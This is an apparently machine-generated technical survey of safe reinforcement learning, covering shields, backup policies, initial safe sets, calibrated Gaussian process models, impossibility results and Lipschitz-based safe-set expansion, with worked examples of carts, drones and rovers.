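# Initial safe sets and backup policies for learning safely in an unknown environment

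## Shields, safe sets and backup policies

A shield checks a learning agent's actions at runtime, allowing those it classifies as safe and replacing the rest. Such shields are used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually learns which behaviour earns more reward. Trying out actions is harmless in a video game, but a delivery drone that learns this way may well fly into a building.

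A shield needs a model of the environment to predict what an action will lead to. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that any guarantee a shield offers is relative to this model. If the model wrongly lists a state as harmless, the shield will not keep the agent out of it. Many real systems have no good enough model in advance, and the natural remedy is to learn one from data while the agent operates. But the shield has to approve the first actions before there are any data, so it needs some initial information from another source. Researchers disagree about what that source should be.

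### States, actions and dynamics

A state is everything about a system at one moment that matters for what happens next, such as a car's position and speed. An action is something the agent can do in that state, like pressing the brake. The dynamics are the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state:

$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t)$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $u_t$ is the action. Some versions add a random disturbance, such as wind. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A violation occurs when the real system breaks its safety constraint, for example by touching a wall.

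The dynamics $f$ are at least partly unknown. Engineers usually know something about them, and *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) writes them as a sum $f = h + g$, where $h$ is a prior model from physics and $g$ is that model's error. Most of the difficulty arises because the agent can measure $f$ for a particular state and action only by bringing the real system into that state and taking that action.

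### Why "no crash yet" is too weak

A car one metre from a wall and travelling towards it at 100 km/h still satisfies the constraint "do not touch the wall", but it will hit the wall in about four hundredths of a second whatever the driver does. A shield that checks only whether the next state is a crash would let the car get this close, and would then have no safe action to substitute.

Control theorists treat it as a basic fact that meeting a constraint at one instant does not guarantee meeting it later, because a violation is already unavoidable from some permitted states (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*). Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, call such situations "no-win scenarios". Könighofer and colleagues call a state "unsafe" if a violation has happened and "dangerous" if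 the environment can force one, and they show how to find all the dangerous states when the model is complete.

In one example, a drone moves over a map of square cells while a south-west wind pushes it off course. The unsafe set starts as the cells in which the drone has hit a building. The next step adds every cell from which, whichever move the agent picks, the wind could push the drone into the unsafe set. This step repeats until it adds no new cells. From any remaining cell, the agent can avoid a collision indefinitely. One cell that looks safe on the map is added in the first round, because a gust can turn a move north or a move east into the same collision.

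This requires a complete, small model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle billions of states, which is still too few for many real applications. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability is a corresponding technique for systems with continuous positions and speeds, but Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Another approach needs less computation because it fixes one escape plan in advance and checks whether that plan still works, rather than finding every possible escape.

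### Invariant sets, recoverable states and backup policies

The escape plan is the backup policy, a simple, trusted rule for acting that takes over when the agent's own action fails the check. In physical systems it is usually called a backup controller. For the car, it could be "brake hard and stay stopped".

The plan needs somewhere to end. An invariant set is a set of states that the system never leaves once inside it, as long as it follows a given policy. The stationary positions in front of the wall form an invariant set under the braking policy, since a stopped car with its brakes on stays where it is. (Some authors use a looser notion, control invariance, which requires only that in each state of the set *some* action keeps the system inside.)

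A state is recoverable if the backup policy can bring the system from there back to an invariant set without violating the constraint on the way. Kim, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Backup-Based Safety Filters*, add a time limit $T$. The policy must satisfy the constraint at every moment up to $T$ and have the system inside the invariant set at $T$. They accept a rule as a backup policy if it keeps the system inside the invariant set and can recover every state in some neighbourhood of that set.

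Whether the car is recoverable depends on its braking distance, which is $v^2/2a$ at speed $v$ and deceleration $a$. On a dry road $a$ might be 8 m/s², so at 100 km/h the car is recoverable if it is more than about 48 metres from the wall. At one metre it is recoverable only below about 14 km/h. A backup policy that brakes half as hard needs about 96 metres to stop from 100 km/h, so recoverability also depends on the backup policy. A skilled driver might swerve around the wall from 40 metres, but a shield that can only brake must treat that state as unrecoverable.

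*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) builds a shield from these parts. At each step, the shield predicts the state that would follow the agent's proposed action and simulates the backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the simulated path stays within the constraints and reaches the invariant set, the shield allows the proposed action; otherwise, the backup policy acts.

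This works because the shield allows an action only if the backup policy would still succeed afterwards, so there is a working backup at the next step and, by the same reasoning, at every step after that. With random disturbances the guarantee is weaker, because each step is allowed a small probability of failure and these probabilities add up. If that probability is at most 1 in 100,000 per step, the probability of a failure over 1,000 steps is at most 1%.

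Kim and colleagues observe that a shield of this kind can be too cautious. Because it tests the backup manoeuvre, it may overrule an agent whose own plan would have been safe. The designer also has to know that the system starts in a state from which the backup policy works. This knowledge is an initial safe set, meaning the states, actions or policies that the designer takes to be safe before collecting any data.

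### Learned models and their error bounds

All the distances above depend on how well the car grips the road. On ice, where the deceleration might be 2 m/s², the car needs about 190 metres to stop, and a shield that assumes a dry road will approve actions that lead to a crash. If the grip isn't known in advance, the shield has to use an estimate and account for how wrong it could be.

The standard tool is the Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a function to noisy measurements. For every state and action, it gives a mean $\mu$, the best estimate, and a width $\sigma$, which measures the uncertainty. The width is small near past measurements and grows with distance from them. How quickly it grows depends on the kernel, a formula the designer chooses to set how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Schoellig and colleagues fit a Gaussian process to terrain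 height, with a stretch of ground left unmeasured. With well-tuned kernel settings, the uncertainty band widened over the gap, but they show that wrong settings can bias the mean and leave the band too narrow.

A shield can rely on the band only if the model is calibrated. Leaving aside some detail about how to measure distance between states, Berkenkamp and colleagues require that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

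$|f(x,u) - \mu(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u)$ for all states $x$ and actions $u$.

The factor $\beta$ makes the band wide enough to contain the truth, and $\delta$ is the chance of failure that the designer will tolerate. The band must contain the truth at every point, because a learning agent may well reach any point where it doesn't. Berkenkamp and colleagues also require the bound to hold after every new batch of data, with the same $\delta$ covering the whole run.

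Suppose the model estimates the car's deceleration at 6 m/s² with a width of 1, and $\beta$ is 2. The true value lies between 4 and 8, so a shield that assumes the worst case, 4, must keep the car at least 96 metres from the wall at 100 km/h. After a few dozen braking tests, the width shrinks to 0.25. The worst case is now 5.5, and 70 metres is enough. States between 70 and 96 metres have joined the safe set, although the car has never braked from them. Adding states to the safe set when data and assumptions together show that they are safe is called safe-set expansion.

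We can also describe this using the model set, which contains all the models of the environment that are still consistent with prior assumptions and data. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, define it as every function that lies inside the band after every round of data so far, so the set can only shrink. A cautious shield approves an action if the action is safe under every model in the set. This approach doesn't require probabilities. Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, assign each state and action a set of possible next states, and call the model well-calibrated if that set always contains the true next state. They aim for zero violations, so an unlikely outcome counts as much as a likely one.

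### Two constants that carry data further

The shield used braking tests at certain places and speeds to judge other places and speeds safe. That inference is only as reliable as the assumption that grip does not change abruptly from one place to the next. Two numbers are commonly used to express assumptions of this kind.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest rate at which its output can change as its input changes. If the constant is $L$, then $|f(z) - f(z')| \le L\,|z - z'|$ for any two inputs $z$ and $z'$. So if a test leaves a safety margin of 3 units, and the margin can change by at most 2 units per metre, every point within 1.5 metres of the test is safe too.

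Each kernel has a family of functions called its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The RKHS norm measures how complex a function in that family is relative to the kernel. According to *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025), the norm is large when the function takes large values or is not smooth. It also limits how fast the function can vary, so *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) describes it as a kind of Lipschitz constant, with similarity under the kernel in place of ordinary distance.

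Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, explain that the usable formulas for a valid $\beta$ require an upper bound on the RKHS norm of the unknown function. The width of the safety band therefore depends on a property of the function the agent is trying to learn. Wendl and colleagues, for example, assume in their proofs that the designer knows both a bound on this norm and the relevant Lipschitz constants.

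### The circular start

Before any measurements, a typical Gaussian process has an uncertainty band of the same width everywhere. For the car, the model set then includes vehicles whose brakes barely work, so a shield that must keep the car safe under every model in the set allows no actions. The car therefore collects no data, and the band never narrows.

Yang and colleagues describe the same loop once it is running. A larger safe zone yields data from a wider area, the data improve the model, and the better model lets the agent certify a larger zone. But the loop cannot start on its own. Yang and colleagues argue that an agent with no model can discover dangerous actions only by taking some, and Berkenkamp and colleagues likewise consider safe learning impossible in general without further assumptions. Goodall gives the shield both an invariant set and a backup controller, but still records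 temporary violations early in training, before the model is well calibrated.

Designers can give a method three kinds of prior knowledge to help it learn safely. A known safe set specifies where the system may start. This set may contain physical states, but when engineers tune a controller on a real machine, as Fiedler and colleagues describe, it contains controller settings, and each trial is a complete run of the machine. A backup policy specifies what to do when the agent's proposed action fails the safety check. Constants such as $L$, or a bound on the RKHS norm, determine how much a measurement in one place can show about another. Without this third kind of knowledge, a method could start safely and stay safe, but never learn that anything outside its starting set was safe.

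Many methods make more than one of the three assumptions. Berkenkamp and colleagues assume both a policy that works within a small region and Lipschitz constants. A method that drops one assumption may need another in its place. *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (Capone, Cosner and colleagues, 2025) does not need a backup controller, but it relies on a control barrier function, a formula that scores each state so that the system stays safe as long as the score does not fall too fast.

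Researchers hold five competing views on what a learning agent should have at the start. Some begin with a small set of states or settings known to be safe and enlarge it by assuming that safety changes smoothly. Others require a verified backup controller and let the agent act freely as long as that controller could still rescue the system. Wendl and colleagues start with a prior policy from a simulator or stored data, which is cautious and usually performs poorly. Others give the agent a mentor, a person or system it can ask for a safe action when it does not know one. Still others accept some violations during learning and try to limit them, for instance by capping their expected total cost.

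## What cannot be learned safely without prior knowledge

All five views have to accept that an agent with no prior knowledge cannot learn without risking a violation. A cart on a rail is enough to show why. Its position must stay between −1 and 1, and it moves according to

$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t$

where $u_t$ is the push from its motor. The designer knows that $a = 1.2$, so the cart drifts outwards when left alone, as if the middle of the rail were the top of a hill. The designer does not know $b$, the effect of the motor. The cart is at 0.9.

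If the agent does nothing, the cart moves to 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, which violates the constraint. So the agent has to push, and the right direction depends on $b$. The push must lie between −2.08 and −0.08 if $b = 1$, and between 0.08 and 2.08 if $b = -1$, for example because the motor is wired backwards. These ranges do not overlap, so no algorithm can choose an action that is safe under both models.

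The designer could fix this by knowing only the sign of $b$ and a range for its value. Suppose $b$ is between 0.5 and 2. With the weakest possible motor, the cart needs a push of at least 0.16 to stay on the rail. With the strongest, a push above 1.04 sends it off the other end. Every $u$ from −1.04 to −0.16 is therefore safe. There is a safe push from every position on the rail as long as the largest possible $b$ is at most 11 times the smallest.

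The cart's starting position also matters. From 0.5, it drifts only to 0.6 in one step. If the designer knows that $b$ lies between −2 and 2, a push of 0.1 shifts the cart by at most 0.2 either way, so the agent can push gently and see which way the push moves the cart. With no bound on $b$, the only push safe under every model is zero. The agent then learns nothing about $b$, and the cart drifts off the rail on the fourth step.

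*Safely Learning Dynamical Systems* (Ahmadi, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2023) turns this kind of reasoning into a general test of whether a system can be learned safely. The experimenter chooses where to start each trial, and a start is safe if the system would stay inside the safety region under every model in the model set. For linear systems with $n$ state variables and exact measurements, the paper gives an algorithm that either identifies the dynamics in at most $n$ trials or proves that no safe procedure could.

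They ran it on systems with four state variables, each confined to the range −1 to 1. The only prior information was that each of the 16 coefficients lay between −4 and 4, so even their signs were unknown. The algorithm still recovered the exact dynamics in four trials in all 100 random cases. This was possible because the experimenter could start close to zero, where even the largest coefficients cannot carry the state out of the region, but a cart that is already at 0.9 cannot start there.

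### Being able to name one safe controller

Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, study a system much like the cart, but with random noise added at every step and with both $a$ and $b$ unknown. The linear quadratic regulator is a standard control problem in which a controller must keep a linear system near zero at low cost. Here the cost of each step is $qx^2 + ru^2$, which increases with both distance from zero and effort. Under Gaussian noise no action can rule out a large jump, so Schiffer and Janson constrain the expected next position, $ax + bu$, rather than the actual one. They judge an algorithm by its regret, which is its extra cost over $T$ steps compared with the best controller in a reference class, chosen with full knowledge of $a$ and $b$.

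They assume the designer knows two things. The first is an interval for $a$ and an interval for $b$, both containing only positive numbers, which correspond to the sign and range in the cart example. The second is a controller, $C^{\text{init}}$, that keeps the expected position within its limits by a margin of $b/\log T$, starting from any position the noise is likely to produce.

The margin shrinks to zero as $T$ grows. Schiffer and Janson say that if we ignore it, assuming $C^{\text{init}}$ is equivalent to assuming that we can identify at least one safe controller, and that safe learning is impossible if we can't. This is because a learning algorithm that is guaranteed to be safe is itself a controller, though a complicated one, so anyone who can write one down has already identified a safe controller. The assumption is therefore close to the weakest one possible, but it still requires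 the designer to solve a good part of the problem before learning starts.

The margin is there to make learning possible. In its first phase, the algorithm runs $C^{\text{init}}$ and adds small random nudges to the actions, and the margin keeps the nudged actions safe. Without nudges, the agent might learn very little. For instance, if a controller always sets $u = -Kx$, the next position is $(a - bK)x$ plus noise, and no amount of data can determine $a$ and $b$ individually.

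Schiffer and Janson show in their appendix that each kind of knowledge can partly replace the other. A designer who has $C^{\text{init}}$ does not need to know the signs in advance, because running it for $\log^{10} T$ steps gives estimates accurate enough to determine them. This works only for extremely long runs, since $\log^{10} T$ is about 250 billion when $T$ is a million.

The replacement in the other direction is more practical. If the noise has a known maximum and the intervals are narrow, the designer can pick any guess $(\hat a, \hat b)$ from them and use $u = -(\hat a/\hat b)\,x$, which would bring the expected position to exactly zero if the guess were right. Writing $s$ for the width of the wider interval, Schiffer and Janson show that the expected position is off by at most

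$\left(1 + \dfrac{a_{\max}}{b_{\min}}\right) |x|\, s$

If the expected position is limited to ±1 and the noise is at most 0.2, the actual position stays within ±1.2. If $a$ is between 1.1 and 1.3 and $b$ is between 0.9 and 1.1, the error is at most 2.44 × 1.2 × 0.2, or about 0.59, so the controller is safe for all values of $a$ and $b$ in these ranges.

Narrow intervals are sufficient for finding a safe controller, but not necessary. If $b$ can be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, a controller designed for $b = 1$ would push the cart from 0.9 to −1.08 if $b$ were really 2, but one designed for $b = 2$ is safe across the whole range. A designer with rather vague knowledge can therefore sometimes still find a safe controller, but has to choose more carefully.

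Schiffer and Janson call a model set feasible if some controller, possibly adaptive, is safe with high probability under every model in the set. The cart at 0.9 with $b = \pm 1$ is infeasible. Feasibility is necessary, and their theorems need only slightly more, namely a known controller that stays safe when small random nudges are added to its actions. In a run of $T$ steps, it must do so only for the first $\sqrt{T}$ or $T^{2/3}$ steps, depending on the theorem, which is 1,000 or 10,000 steps when $T$ is a million. They argue informally that the difference between this condition and feasibility disappears as $T$ grows. The theorems still assume that the problem is feasible and that the designer knows a controller that proves it.

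I would not treat those as the same thing, and neither do they: a safe controller can exist without anyone having found it.

 Finding one is separate work, and it comes before the learning.

### A safe start from which the agent learns nothing

In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a setting without dynamics. In each round the agent picks an action $a$, observes its loss, and receives a noisy measurement of $f^*(a)$, which must never be above zero. The agent does not know $f^*$, only a family of functions that contains it. A safe action stays safe, so the agent can repeat it forever. Even so, Sridharan and Yoo conclude that learning without violations is impossible unless the agent starts with an initial safe set, which here is a set of actions that are safe under every function in the family.

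Their algorithm keeps a model set and derives two sets of actions from it. The pessimistic set contains the actions that are safe under every remaining function, and the optimistic set contains those that are safe under at least one. The best safe action is very probably in the optimistic set, but the agent may choose only from the pessimistic set. The agent does well if the pessimistic set grows to include good actions.

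Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the safe set never grows. Actions are vectors, the constraint is $f \cdot a \le 0$ for an unknown vector $f$ of length at most 1, and the initial safe set is $\{0\}$.

- The zero action is safe, because $f \cdot 0 = 0$ for every $f$.
- Any other action $a$ is unsafe if $f$ happens to point in the same direction as $a$, so the pessimistic set contains only zero.
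- The agent plays zero and measures zero plus noise. It would have measured the same under any $f$, so it cannot rule out a single model.
- In the next round it faces exactly the same choice.

The agent is stuck forever, although about half of all directions are safe. If it were free to try any action, it would soon learn $f$, because linear functions have a small eluder dimension. Sridharan and Yoo use this dimension to measure how hard $f$ is to learn. It is roughly the number of informative measurements an agent can make before it can predict the rest.

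With a little slack, however, the agent can learn safely. Suppose the constraint is $f \cdot a \le b$ for a known positive $b$, and the initial safe set is a ball of radius $b$ around zero. The agent can then take a small step in every direction and learn $f$ from what it measures. Sridharan and Yoo prove that for linear losses the regret is at most of order $(d/b)\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, where $d$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the radius doubles this bound, and the bound grows without limit as the radius approaches zero, which is consistent with the $\{0\}$ example.

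An initial safe set can be as small as a single point. Ahmadi and colleagues describe a linear system with two state variables, both of which must stay between 1 and 3, where (1, 1) is the only start known to be safe at first. The system moves from there to (1, 2), which rules out enough models to show that other starts are safe, including (2, 1). A trial from (2, 1) then determines the last unknown coefficient. A trial from zero would not rule out any linear models, because they all predict the same outcome there. An initial safe set must therefore contain at least one point where the models still considered possible predict different outcomes.

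Engineers can easily meet the safety part of this requirement. *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) gives the example of a robot arm that has to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. Settings that barely move the arm are safe but perform badly, and whether engineers can use them to learn about larger movements depends on what else the designer assumes.

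### Getting stuck later on

An agent can also learn a good deal at first and then have no safe way to learn more. For example, a delivery robot may know that two corridors are safe, while a third is much shorter but may have a floor too weak to carry the robot. The robot can measure the first two floors as often as it likes without learning anything about the third. Suppose the third floor is in fact strong enough, and the loss per trip is 0.5 or 0.4 through the known corridors but would be 0.1 through the third.

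Sridharan and Yoo call such a set of actions non-expandable. Every action in the set is safe, but for each action outside it, some function in the family agrees with $f^*$ everywhere in the set and makes that action unsafe. Their Proposition 4.6 shows that if the best action in a non-expandable set loses at least $c^*$ more per round than the best safe action overall, any algorithm guaranteed to satisfy the constraint has a regret of at least $c^* T$ after $T$ rounds. For the robot, $c^*$ is 0.3, so its regret after 1,000 trips is at least 300.

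To prove this, suppose the algorithm is given the whole non-expandable set as its initial safe set, along with the exact value of $f^*$ for every action in the set. This extra information can only help. But every action outside the set is still unsafe under some function that fits everything the algorithm knows, so an algorithm with a safety guarantee cannot take it, and it loses $c^*$ in every round. A robot that ignored safety would do better in this building, but it would fall through the floor in another building where all its measurements had been the same.

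Theorem 4.7 gives a condition for when this happens. In each round, Sridharan and Yoo compare the agent's extra loss from having to choose a pessimistic action with the information it could gain from that action, which they measure by how much the remaining models disagree about it. A constant $\kappa$ sets the exchange rate between loss and information:

$V_\kappa = \text{extra loss} - \kappa \times \text{disagreement}$

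Suppose that, for some positive $\kappa$, the long-run average of $V_\kappa$ stays above zero whatever rule the agent uses to choose its pessimistic actions. Then no algorithm with a safety guarantee can bring its average regret per round down to zero. The agent keeps giving up reward to stay safe and learns too little in return. Eventually it knows $f^*$ almost perfectly inside its safe set but still cannot safely act outside it.

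The theorem covers a simplified case in which the losses are the same in every round, and it describes the limit of an endless run, so it does not quantify the loss in a short one. The proposition does apply to short runs, because the loss starts in the first round if there is a non-expandable set. Both results assume that the agent must be safe in every round, and Sridharan and Yoo show that much of the difficulty disappears if violations only have to be small on average. An agent that is allowed to ask a mentor can also learn about actions that it could not safely test.

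More recent methods still assume a safe start. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) starts the system in a known safe set, as earlier methods dating back to 2015 did. It suggests constructing such a set by sampling models from the model set and computing a common Lyapunov function for them near a resting point. (A Lyapunov function works like a measure of energy. If it never rises, the system cannot escape the set.) *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from prior policies that are safe, with a margin, under every model in the initial set. Since the model set can only shrink, these policies remain safe and the method always has a safe option. It stops only if no safe policy meets its exploration requirement, so here too the system can be safe but unable to learn more.

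### Doing without a safe initial policy

One result seems to get around all this. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, keep a system safe from the start without a stabilising initial policy and with almost no data. Their system moves continuously rather than in steps, and its velocity is

$\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)\,u$

where $f$, the system's own motion, is completely unknown apart from being smooth enough and bounded on bounded regions.

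They first prove an impossibility theorem. If the system is exactly on the edge of the safe set and the agent sees only the current state, then for any action the agent chooses, there is some $f$ that pushes outwards harder than the action pushes inwards, so the system leaves the safe set. This is true even if the agent knows $g$ exactly.

Any history, however short, removes the problem. The agent can measure its velocity just before the present moment, $f(x) + g(x)\,u_{\text{last}}$, without knowing $f$. The state cannot jump, so $f(x)$ is the same an instant later, and changing the input by $\Delta u$ changes the velocity by $g(x)\,\Delta u$. The agent therefore needs to know only which way its inputs act and roughly how strongly.

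In one simulation by Ray and colleagues, the system $\dot x = 1.5x + u$ must stay between −0.2 and 0.2 and starts at 0.1999. The original controller, $u = -x$, is too weak, and the system drifts outwards at a speed of about 0.1. An agent that can measure this speed can correct the drift without knowing the coefficient 1.5. If it knew only that $g$, the factor multiplying the input, was between 0.5 and 2, it could change the input by −0.3. This would change the velocity by between −0.15 and −0.6, enough to turn the system around in every case. Ray and colleagues report that their method was safe throughout, including the early period when the five adaptive methods they compared it with did not yet have enough data to behave safely. If the system starts outside the safe set, the same rule brings it back within a time the designer can set, provided the inputs can be large enough.

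The designer still has to supply a good deal:

- the directions in which the inputs act, and a range for the strength of each, with its sign;
- as many independent inputs as there are state variables;
- a differentiable barrier function, which scores how far each state is from danger;
- a start inside the safe set, if there are to be no violations at all;
- continuous, noise-free observation, and inputs with no preset limit.

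These results are consistent with the others. The sign and the range are exactly what the cart needed. Schiffer and Janson's requirement that someone can name a safe controller is also met, because the correction rule is a safe controller that the designer can write down without knowing $f$. Sridharan and Yoo's lower bound, which concerns how well a safe agent can eventually perform, still applies. Ray and colleagues prove that their agent stays safe and that the correction does not bias its learning updates, but not that its regret is low.

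Ray and colleagues' assumptions are also stricter than their examples suggest. They offer a bicycle as a system that meets the assumptions, since everyone knows that steering left turns it left. But their bicycle has two state variables and only one input, the steering angle, which is too few for the theorem to apply. The four-variable vehicle on which they tested the method in reinforcement learning also has too few inputs. Their method had no safety violations during training in that simulation, while two standard learning algorithms did, but the proof does not cover this result. The simulation also ran in steps of 0.02 seconds, and in reinforcement learning the guarantee holds only in the limit as the steps become infinitely short. They leave systems with discrete steps or noise to future work.

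With continuous observation, even the sign turns out to be dispensable. In 1983 the control theorist Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth adaptive controller could stabilise every system in a certain simple class if it did not know the sign of the input's effect. Nussbaum proved him wrong by constructing one. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2020), in *Funnel control of nonlinear systems*, use a similar idea to keep a system's output within a chosen distance of a target path. Let $w$ be the error as a fraction of that distance. In the simplest case, one of their controllers is

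$u = s \sin(s)\, w, \quad s = \dfrac{1}{1 - w^2}$

As the error approaches the limit, $s$ grows towards infinity and $s \sin(s)$ swings between ever larger positive and negative values. The controller therefore pushes one way, then the other, harder each time, until a push is both strong enough and in the right direction to keep the error from reaching the limit. Berger and colleagues prove that the error stays strictly inside the limit if it starts there, the controller can measure the output at every instant, and the system belongs to a broad class that responds suitably to large inputs. Although the controller uses only current measurements, this result is consistent with the impossibility theorem of Ray and colleagues, because their proof starts the system exactly on the edge.

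The cart at 0.9 cannot use this trick, because it gets one push per step. By the time the agent sees that it has pushed the wrong way, the cart is off the rail. The trick also needs a strong motor. According to *Model Predictive Control for output tracking with prescribed performance* (2026), the inputs in funnel control stay finite, but nobody can predict how large they will get without knowing the system. *Input-constrained funnel control of nonlinear systems* (2022) adds that a controller with limited inputs cannot keep the error within a fixed limit for every target path. It proposes adjusting the limit during the run instead of fixing it in advance, but this does not help when the limit is a physical barrier such as a wall.

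## Growing a known safe set by assuming smoothness

When a rover lands on level ground, its operators know little about the surrounding terrain, but they know that the rover is safe where it stands and that the ground a short way off is unlikely to be much steeper. One view of safe learning holds that an agent can start with just these two pieces of knowledge. The agent begins in a small initial safe set, often called a safe seed, and measures its safety margin there. If the margin is large, the spots nearby must be safe too, so the agent can move there, measure again and repeat.

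The view is attractive because learning can start from a small safe set. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) needs only a single state with an action that leads back to it, such as a place where the rover can stand still, and does not need a backup policy. Engineers who tune a working machine already have a seed in its current settings. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) starts from one such set of controller settings for a four-rotor drone.

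The smoothness assumption is hard to object to in principle, since without it the agent could infer nothing from a measurement about places it had not visited. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that control engineers routinely assume Lipschitz continuity. Slopes, temperatures and forces usually change gradually, though a cliff edge is an exception.

Much of this work builds on an algorithm called SafeOpt. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) tested it on film recommendations and therapeutic spinal cord stimulation. SafeOpt looks for the input that gives the best result while keeping every result above a safety threshold. Before each trial, such as a drone flight, it lists the safe inputs that might beat the best result so far or enlarge the safe set. It then tries the one whose result is most uncertain.

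### The expansion rule

Let $g(s)$ measure how safe state $s$ is, and call the state safe if $g(s)$ is at least a threshold $h$. The agent does not know $g$, but its measurements give it a lower bound $l(s')$ for each state $s'$ in the safe set. The rule certifies a new state $s$ if some state $s'$ in the safe set satisfies

$l(s') - L\,d(s, s') \ge h$

where $d(s,s')$ is the distance between the two states and $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $g$. The proof that $s$ really is safe takes one line:

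$g(s) \ge g(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge l(s') - L\,d(s,s') \ge h$

The first inequality holds because $g$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, the second because $l$ is a valid lower bound, and the third is the rule itself. In *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) use induction to extend this guarantee to the whole run. The seed is safe by assumption, and if every state certified so far is safe, the next one is too. Given a large enough $L$, which the designer has to supply, the argument fails only if a lower bound is wrong somewhere. They make the bounds wide enough that the probability of this, over all states and all time steps, is at most $\delta$.

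SafeOpt can jump to any input it has certified as safe, because an engineer can type in new settings, but a rover has to drive to each new place. SafeMDP, an algorithm by Turchetta and colleagues, therefore adds two requirements. It also assumes that the agent knows exactly where each action leads, so the only unknown is how safe each place is.

- The agent must be able to reach the new state in one step from the current safe set.
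- It must also be able to return to that set from the new state, passing only through states that the expansion rule has certified.

The second requirement rules out, for example, a flat area at the foot of a ledge that the rover can drop off but not climb. The rover would be safe there, but it could never explore anywhere else.

To choose where to measure next, SafeMDP takes the states where an optimistic measurement would certify at least one new state as safe and selects the one with the widest uncertainty. The agent travels there by the shortest path inside the safe set. SafeMDP keeps the tightest bounds found so far for each state, so a later, noisier estimate cannot remove a state from the set.

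### A row of five cells

Suppose the ground consists of five cells in a row, numbered 0 to 4, with true safety margins of 2.5, 2.1, 1.6, 0.7 and −0.2. A cell is safe if its margin is at least 0, so only cell 4 is unsafe. The margin changes by at most 1 from one cell to the next, so $L = 1$ per cell. The rover starts in cell 0, can drive in both directions, and has a sensor accurate to within 0.3.

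For simplicity, suppose every reading is exactly right. The rover cannot rely on this, so it still subtracts 0.3 from each reading to get a lower bound, and another 1 for each cell of distance. The table shows the margin each measurement guarantees in the cells further along.

| Measured cell | True margin | Lower bound | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −0.8 | −1.8 |
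| 1 | 2.1 | 1.8 | – | 0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1.3 | – | – | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | – | – | – | −0.6 |

The first measurement certifies cells 1 and 2. Measuring in cell 1 certifies no new cells, because it guarantees a margin of only −0.2 in cell 3. Measuring in cell 2 certifies cell 3, and the expansion stops there. More measurements cannot certify cell 4. A valid lower bound never exceeds the measured cell's true margin, and the rule subtracts at least as much as the margin can fall between that cell and cell 4, so the guarantee for cell 4 cannot exceed its true margin of −0.2.

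The rule can also leave out safe ground. If the true margin of cell 4 were 0.5, the table would look the same and the rover would still stop at cell 3. A cell needs a lower bound of at least 1 to certify a neighbour, which with these readings means a true margin of at least 1.3. A cell with a smaller margin can't certify its neighbours, even if the ground beyond it is safe. Better measurements and a finer map both help. If the rover averages repeated readings until the error is 0.1, and divides each cell in two so that $L$ is 0.5 per half-cell, then cell 3 has a lower bound of 0.6 and can certify the half-cell next to it.

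Turchetta and colleagues prove a guarantee that compares SafeMDP with two imaginary explorers that start from the same seed. One knows the safety of every state in its safe set to within a tolerance $\epsilon$, and the other knows it exactly. With high probability, SafeMDP eventually certifies every state that the first explorer could, and only states that the second could. In the row of cells, with $\epsilon = 0.3$, both explorers would end up with cells 0 to 3, and so does the rover.

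### When the dynamics are unknown too

SafeMDP assumes that the agent knows where its actions lead. When the dynamics are unknown, the agent has to learn this too. Berkenkamp and colleagues split the dynamics into a prior model and its unknown error. They keep the learning safe with a Lyapunov function $v$, which their theory takes as given.

A Lyapunov function $v$ is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. Consider the set of states where $v$ is at most some number $c$. If a policy lowers $v$ at every step from every state in this set other than the goal, a system that starts in the set stays there and eventually settles at the goal. Such a set is called a region of attraction. For a mechanical system, total energy is a natural candidate for $v$.

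A learned model predicts the next state only to within an error band, so Berkenkamp and colleagues require $v$ to fall even in the worst case inside the band. For example, if a cart's goal is the middle of a rail and $v = x^2$, where $x$ is the cart's distance from the middle, then $v$ falls whenever a step brings the cart closer to the middle.

- At 0.5, the model predicts a move to 0.3, give or take 0.1. The worst case is 0.4, which is closer to the middle, so the check passes.
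- At 0.9, the model predicts 0.7, give or take 0.3. The worst case is 1.0, which is further out, so the check fails.
- After more measurements, the band at 0.9 narrows to 0.1 either way. The worst case is now 0.8, and the check passes.

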